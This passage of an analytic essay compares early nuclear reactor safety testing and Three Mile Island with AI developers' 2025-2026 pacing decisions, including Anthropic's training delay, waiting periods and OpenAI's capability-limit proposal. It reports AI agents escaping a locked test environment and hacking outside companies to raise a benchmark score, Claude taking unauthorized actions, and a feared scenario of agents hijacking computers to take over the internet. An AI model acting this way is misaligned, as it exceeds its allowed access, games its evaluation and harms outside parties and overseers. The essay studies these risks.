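The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and it was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce. Critics called for a halt to licensing, so the AEC held public hearings from January 1972 to July 1973. The transcript is more than 22,000 pages long and records disagreements among the AEC's own experts. The final rules made small but important changes to the interim ones. Utilities ordered another 101 reactors from 1971 to 1973.

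This is close to Collingridge's dilemma. The evidence arrived after utilities, manufacturers and the regulator had committed themselves, and each had a reason to treat it as a problem to manage rather than a reason to stop.

#### What waiting would have involved

There were two reasons to test first: a severe accident could contaminate land for decades, and a utility couldn't recover the money it had sunk in a plant. But researchers could only partly study emergency cooling in advance, because a small reactor may not behave like a large one. After the 1978 test at the small LOFT reactor, Time reported that emergency water reached the core after 17 seconds and cooled the fuel from 516°C to 149°C, well before it could melt. Critics replied that LOFT had less than 2 percent of the output of a typical plant. A convincing full-scale test would have put a full-sized reactor at risk.

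Delay also had drawbacks. Demand for electricity was doubling about every ten years, and the main alternative was coal, whose smoke harms health. Waiting for the test planned for 1968 might have been acceptable, but waiting until 1978 would have been much harder to justify. The extra ten years came largely from the AEC's decisions about priorities and funding. A plan to wait for research therefore has to include funding for that research, because otherwise the wait may never end.

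Utilities could also have kept ordering plants of about Oyster Creek's size until the results came in. That would have been the kind of pilot stage the speed-limit model recommends. But utilities expected cheaper electricity from larger plants, and neither manufacturer had much reason to hold back while the other was selling them.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, less than four months after the first LOFT test, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The instrument readings were confusing, and the operators did not realize what was happening. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators cut its flow to a trickle, and about half of the core melted.

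The containment building held, and less than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer in the region that researchers could attribute to the accident. The cause was a small mechanical failure, which the operators then made much worse. The NRC and the industry had assumed that the most likely cause of such an accident would be a break in a large pipe.

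An earlier LOFT test would probably not have prevented the accident, since it was designed to study a large break and would have shown that the cooling system worked. Research on small leaks, control-room displays and operator training would have been more useful. This is the risk Ord described, that early safety work can focus on the wrong problem. Four years before the accident, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. In both cases, people learned of the weakness from experience before research identified it.

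The Three Mile Island accident changed the research at LOFT. Between 1978 and 1985 the facility ran 38 accident scenarios, including a simulation of Three Mile Island, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility*. GAO's *This Country's Most Expensive Light Water Reactor Safety Test Facility* (1976) includes a question the Senate asked that year about why nobody was using the reactor for a meltdown experiment. Researchers did not deliberately melt any of its fuel until July 1985. By the end of that year, 96 commercial reactors had operating licenses.

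The history only partly fits the theory. Building first did not lead to the catastrophe that the tests were meant to rule out, and the emergency cooling system worked when it was needed. The better evidence against building first concerns cost and public trust.

### What the late research cost

Changing a finished plant costs more than changing its design. Suppose a safety improvement costs 1 unit per plant at the design stage and 5 in a plant that is already running. If engineers discover the need when 13 plants are running, as in 1968, and include the improvement in the designs of the next 57, the total is 13 × 5 + 57 = 122. If they discover it when all 70 are running, as in 1978, the total is 70 × 5 = 350.

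After the Three Mile Island accident, AIF (1980), a report for the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, estimated that the NRC's draft list of new requirements would cost $3.5 billion in equipment and engineering and another $32 billion in delays and shutdowns. The total per reactor ranged from $28 million to $700 million. These figures are probably too high, because the industry was arguing for a shorter list and assumed that the NRC would drop nothing. The proportions are still informative, since idle plants account for 90 percent of the total.

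Other evidence suggests that late safety research was only one of several causes of rising costs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis of the Role of Regulation* (1989) examined what utilities spent on modifying and repairing five reactors between 1978 and 1987. Regulation accounted for 34 to 40 percent of the spending at three plants and about 65 percent at the fourth. At one plant, regulation accounted for only 19 percent of spending in 1984, the peak year. These shares overstate the effect of late research, because many rules did not concern questions that earlier experiments could have answered.

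Costs were also rising before the accident. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Costs* (1995) reports that spending on modifications and major repairs rose 17 percent a year after inflation from 1974 to 1984. It attributes the rise to NRC requirements and aging plants.

Construction costs have a similar mix of causes. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, found that 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering services and supervision. They also found that about 30 percent of the rise in the containment building's cost from 1976 to 2017 came from safety inspections and similar interruptions to the work. Much of the rest came from design changes and from falling productivity that safety rules did not directly cause. In one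 survey, workers blamed missing materials and tools for 27 percent of their unproductive time.

The building boom had already ended before the accident. Reactor orders fell from 42 in 1973 to 4 in 1975, and by the end of 1978 utilities had canceled 53 of the 124 reactors they would eventually cancel. Weak demand for electricity and trouble with financing explain part of the decline.

Late research may also have caused a less visible problem by leaving regulators unsure which changes mattered, which would have made it hard to set priorities. GAO found in the 1980s that NRC staff had not analyzed whether individual modifications would substantially improve safety. Utilities seeking a license usually made the changes the staff asked about anyway, because leaving a finished plant idle while they argued would have been more expensive.

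The AEC's handling of the tests also damaged its credibility. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how the utilities, the AEC and the congressional committee controlled nuclear policy together until citizens' groups and ambitious politicians ended that control in the 1970s. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the NRC. Unlike Berg's group, which announced a possible danger of recombinant DNA before anyone had evidence of it, the AEC had evidence of a danger and tried to keep it quiet. But nuclear power also faced disputes over radiation and river pollution, so it is hard to say how much trust an open response would have preserved.

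### Waste as a second problem left for later

The industry also postponed the disposal of radioactive waste. By 1957 scientists had agreed that deep salt deposits were the best place for it. The AEC did not announce a site until 1970, when it named an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, without having thoroughly studied the geology and groundwater. The state geologist and other scientists objected. Their objections proved right, and the plan collapsed in 1972.

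Postponing this work was more defensible than postponing the cooling tests. Waste builds up slowly, and operators can store used fuel at the plant for decades, so a delay of a few years created little immediate danger. But the geological study would have cost little and should have come before the announcement. The United States still has no permanent repository for used fuel. The Manhattan Institute's *Is There a Future for Nuclear Power in the United States?* calls the obstacle a political logjam and proposes looking for communities that want to host a repository. Waste disposal might have been a manageable technical problem with 20 reactors, but it now depends partly on getting a community's consent.

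Some problems can safely wait because the harm is limited and the remedy is already well known. One example is the warm water that nuclear plants released, which could harm fish. Utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers, but by 1971 most new plants on inland waterways included cooling equipment.

### How far three cases can go

Knowing the outcome makes it hard to judge the decisions fairly. The 1974 DNA moratorium looks unnecessary because the experiments proved safe, but it would look wise if one of them had started an epidemic, even though the scientists would have had the same information when they made the decision.

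Counterfactuals are also difficult to establish. In 1914 the aircraft maker Glenn Curtiss flew Langley's rebuilt machine, and the Smithsonian displayed it as the first airplane "capable" of flight. Orville Wright objected that Curtiss had modified it significantly, as Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines* recounts. People disagreed about what the flight showed even though they could examine the machine, so any claim about what an earlier LOFT test would have changed has to be tentative.

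Famous examples are also a biased sample. People remember the Wrights because they succeeded. An inventor who spent years on gliders and never reached the engine would be a case where working on control first failed, but hardly anyone would write about him. A fair test would list every program that faced the choice, and only then look at the results. Even Glass's sample of weapons doesn't do this, because it leaves out the canceled ones.

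Most importantly, no failure in these cases prevented people from trying again. The Wrights could repair a glider, and the owners of other reactors could learn from Three Mile Island. Even after the far worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986, which made a large area uninhabitable, other countries could still change their own reactors. Three programs without an unrecoverable catastrophe are weak evidence that such catastrophes are rare. If each program had a 60 percent chance of ending in one, all three would still avoid it about 6 percent of the time. A longer record would help less than one might hope in estimating the risk of a disaster that leaves no survivors, because any historian able to examine the record would find no such disaster in it, however high the risk had been.

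## What AI developers said and did in 2025 and 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally promised to pause whenever a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to contain them. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a critical online article, Anthropic would now pause only if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the danger had become "material".

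Anthropic reasoned that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. According to Fudan University's summary, an Anthropic report made a similar argument, favoring a coordinated slowdown but holding that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less.

Dropping the promise gave Anthropic more flexibility, which has value in real options theory. But flexibility is worth having only if the company will use it well, and the owners of gold mines were slow to close mines that were already open. A fixed promise also lets rivals know what to expect, which helps if each will hold back only when it thinks the others will.

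### The July letter as an option

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (2026). Altman also said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

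A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 had signed by July 29. The text appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an essay by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The signatories warn that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all frontier AI development, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

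The signers asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown itself. That ability is a real option in the strict sense. Suppose a slowdown has a 20 percent chance of proving necessary, and is worth 100 if it is necessary and −30 if it is not. Slowing down now regardless has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 30 = −4. Spending 5 on the tools for a slowdown, and slowing down only if necessary, has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15.

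The second figure assumes that the warning comes in time and that governments then use the tools. If they would use them only half the time, the option is worth 5, and if they would use them less than a quarter of the time, it is not worth buying. So the letter's signers need some agreement about what evidence would trigger a slowdown, as well as technology for verifying one.

By the evening of July 28, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter, according to a count in Mowshowitz's essay that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate.

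### Why pace in 2026 and not in 2023

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing that developers should already be slowing down. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also thought that a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

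He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If slowing down gained developers even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, he wrote, they could greatly reduce the risk.

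This is a claim that safety productivity has risen, so that a month of control research removes more danger in 2026 than it did in 2023, because researchers have better systems to study. By itself, that would be a reason to wait even longer, since the models of 2028 should be even better to study. The argument for pacing now also depends on the danger of waiting to be rising, which is why Amodei's two reasons matter. In Gan's monthly model, too, a pause loses its value once the laboratory has a dangerous system.

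The online essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that an early pause keeps people from learning when the critical period will come. It proposes a brake that regulators can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate. Koh and Sanguanmoo derived much the same design from a formal model.

The comparison with bacteria fits some kinds of control research better than others. It is convincing for experiments on how models deceive their testers. It is much less convincing for protecting model weights, training more researchers, or building the tools that the July letter asked for, none of which required a model capable of deception. Three more years of that work before 2026 would have been useful, and Ord had argued in 2014 that such work is worth most when people do it early. (A developer could have paid for it without pausing anything, of course.)

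#### Evidence that would test the claim

One experiment would give two teams the same budget to each develop a method of detecting hidden flaws, the first using only models from 2023 and the second using models from 2026. Both would then test their methods on a newer model in which a third team had planted flaws. If the first team found nearly as many as the second, the older models were more useful for developing these methods than Amodei believes.

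Developers could also record how much effort it takes to reduce a known failure. Suppose 100 researcher-years once cut the rate of some harmful behavior from 8 percent to 4 percent, and the same effort now cuts it from 8 percent to 1 percent. That is three halvings instead of one, so research has become three times as productive by this measure. The measure would be misleading if models had only learned to behave well during tests, so researchers would need to check how the models behave outside tests.

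The size of the effect is also in dispute. Lifland writes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even with AI systems helping with the research. If both he and Amodei mean a tenfold reduction, achieving it in 18 months requires research to remove 12 percent of the remaining danger each month, while achieving it in ten years requires only 1.9 percent a month. At the rate Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's earlier judgments, 8.3 percent a month, it would take a little over two years.

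Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. The complaint is fair about the numbers, because Amodei gives a plausible reason why research has become more productive but nothing that would distinguish 12 percent a month from 2 percent.

### What Anthropic did

Anthropic had already slowed some of its work before the September essay. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, and paused new product features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Fortune (2026) adds that these moves began in April, and that the company blocked most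 outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

In November Anthropic took several more steps, which Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, describes:

- It delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and will delay it further if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.
- It moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens from the same teams in recent months.
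- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improved.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing.
- It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the waiting period is an experiment. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

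With these steps, the company put control first for particular models, even though it no longer promised to pause alone. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. OpenAI's two-week pause, by contrast, followed a breach, and a developer that stops only after an incident has already run the risk that the incident revealed.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay cost. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss, though the shares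 had been trading for less than two weeks and other news may have moved them.

The exit criteria for the reassigned engineers may be the best-designed of these measures, because they make the return to capability work depend on a result, whereas the 14 days will end regardless of what the tests show. But a fixed period is easier for outsiders to verify. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a short fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a set number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might grow to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear only when many agents work together, take longer to find.

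Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the earlier steps were a good start but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. The same criticism applies to the November delay, since Anthropic alone will judge in January whether it is satisfied.

### How much time these steps buy

Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Waiting periods do more, because they apply to every new model:

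| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges, and his estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

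The pretraining delay gains so little time because the company's research continues. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas on a small scale with the models they have, and whatever they discover will go into the January run. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given them. If the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late loses the company 6 percent of 42 days' research, or about two and a half days.

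A waiting period works in the same way but recurs with each new model. If each model makes research 10 percent faster, a 14-day wait delays research by 1.4 days per model, or 14 days over ten models. The delays also compound, because slower research delays the next model too. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect stays small because researchers keep working with the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

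In a footnote that Rojas quotes, Amodei writes that continuing smaller-scale work will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, whereas Lifland estimates that about 95 percent of it disappears. Both could be right if Amodei means the delay to the next model and Lifland means the delay to dangerous capabilities, since a model can arrive a month late while its successors arrive almost on time.

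A measure that slows research itself would gain more time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete grows. It assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of task length halves too, so a doubling that used to take six months would take a year. The paper describes this assumption as contestable, because AI systems might improve their algorithms without more compute. But if it is right, postponing a pretraining run could temporarily speed up other research by freeing compute for experiments.

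None of the steps so far comes close to the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by roughly 120 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months.

#### A short delay can still be worthwhile

Amodei wanted the pretraining delay both to postpone dangerous capabilities and to give Anthropic time to improve the security and alignment of one model before it existed. Anthropic can achieve the second aim even if the date of superintelligence hardly moves. The more than 100 people reassigned to this work would contribute about 12 person-years in six weeks, and more than 100 if they stay for a year, so the reassignment probably matters more than the delay.

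Because the delay would postpone superintelligence only slightly, it would also do the public little harm. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, puts the average person's risk of dying at 0.75 percent a year. If safe superintelligence would eliminate that risk, postponing it by six weeks would raise each person's chance of dying by 0.09 percentage points, and postponing it by two and a half days would raise it by 0.005 points. Safety work that lowered the risk of catastrophe by even a hundredth of a percentage point would make up for the shorter postponement. It is therefore inconsistent to dismiss the delay for gaining no time and also blame it for holding back cures.

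### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers across the industry agree on limits to their models' capability and not cross them until researchers can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple version of this idea.

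The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. Pachocki himself says that companies' figures are hard to compare, that perplexity doesn't correspond to particular dangers, that it misses progress made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game it, for instance by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. They would welcome the limits but prefer other ways to slow down.

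Pachocki's rule has an advantage over a fixed delay because it ties the next step in capability to the results of control research. It would also make that research more urgent for the companies, since they could not advance without it. But each company would gain from declaring the milestone met, so the rule would need an outside judge and a milestone that is hard to fake.

Amodei proposes something similar in law. A government would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Westover objects that blocking dangerous models leaves other dangers in place. For example, thieves could steal a company's new algorithms even if the company never builds a dangerous model with them.

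The two companies differ mainly in what they propose to measure. Axios notes that neither is stopping. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But a company that has not said in advance what evidence would change its mind can always decide that the evidence so far is too weak.

Lifland instead wants companies to pause AI research first, as soon as possible, and the United States to try very hard for an agreement with China. He would have development resume only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

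### The case for and against restraint

Carlsmith gives the fullest account of both sides in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. His basic argument is that safety research takes time. He argues that anyone who admits humanity might need more time than a race allows, but still opposes restraint, is in effect planning to lose if it does need more time.

Carlsmith then asks how much a delay must achieve to be worthwhile in an ideal world, where everyone slows down together and resumes when it makes sense. He assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, in addition to the 0.75 percent yearly risk to individuals. Under these assumptions, delay is worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily manage this for several years, though perhaps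 not for decades.

The same calculation is a reason not to pause until someone has a formal proof of safety, because the other risks could eventually outweigh the benefit. Carlsmith therefore recommends deciding again at each new level of capability instead of planning one long pause.

Like Katzke and Futerman, he thinks the race may be a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes, so the country has good reason to race only if its rival is racing. The tools in the July letter could help each side trust the other.

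Carlsmith's objections concern how restraint would work in practice. He argues that international limits on AI could concentrate power in whoever enforces them, give authoritarian governments an advantage, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress could also build up during a pause and then arrive all at once, before society has adapted. Meanwhile, existing AI may make the world more dangerous by making biological weapons easier to create, which he counts as a reason to pause earlier if anyone is going to pause.

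Most of these objections apply to restraint that governments impose on everyone. A company that uses part of its lead to work on safety, as Anthropic did in November, doesn't concentrate power or need anyone's permission. But this kind of restraint can last only as long as the company's lead, so Carlsmith supports preparing for collective restraint now, while accepting that later evidence could show that it shouldn't be used.

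### What companies spend on safety, and what it achieves

No AI developer appears to have published a measurement of the share of its staff or compute that goes to safety research. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks, but he gave no number. The reassignments show how much Anthropic's safety staff grew, but not how large it was before. The 150 engineers were just under 3 percent of the 5,567 Anthropic employees that LinkedIn listed in July, and 100 technical employees are just under 2 percent.

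The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety research. It suggests starting at about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent it all on capabilities instead. It expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work, so even an honest company would have trouble reporting its share. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) says outside researchers should be doing technical groundwork for a pause, including assessments of compute allocation.

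There also seems to be no measure of how much danger the research removes. Gan and Bostrom assume the rates in their models. Companies can count the people they move to safety work and the days they wait, but neither number shows whether a January model will be safer than a November one would have been.

Researchers know more about the speed of capability building than about the speed of safety research. ABC News reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If safety research has not sped up as much, six weeks of it now has to address about twice as much new capability as it did in 2025. METR or another evaluator with the same access could also measure safety research by recording how much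 staff time and compute go into fixing each known failure and how far the failure rate then falls.
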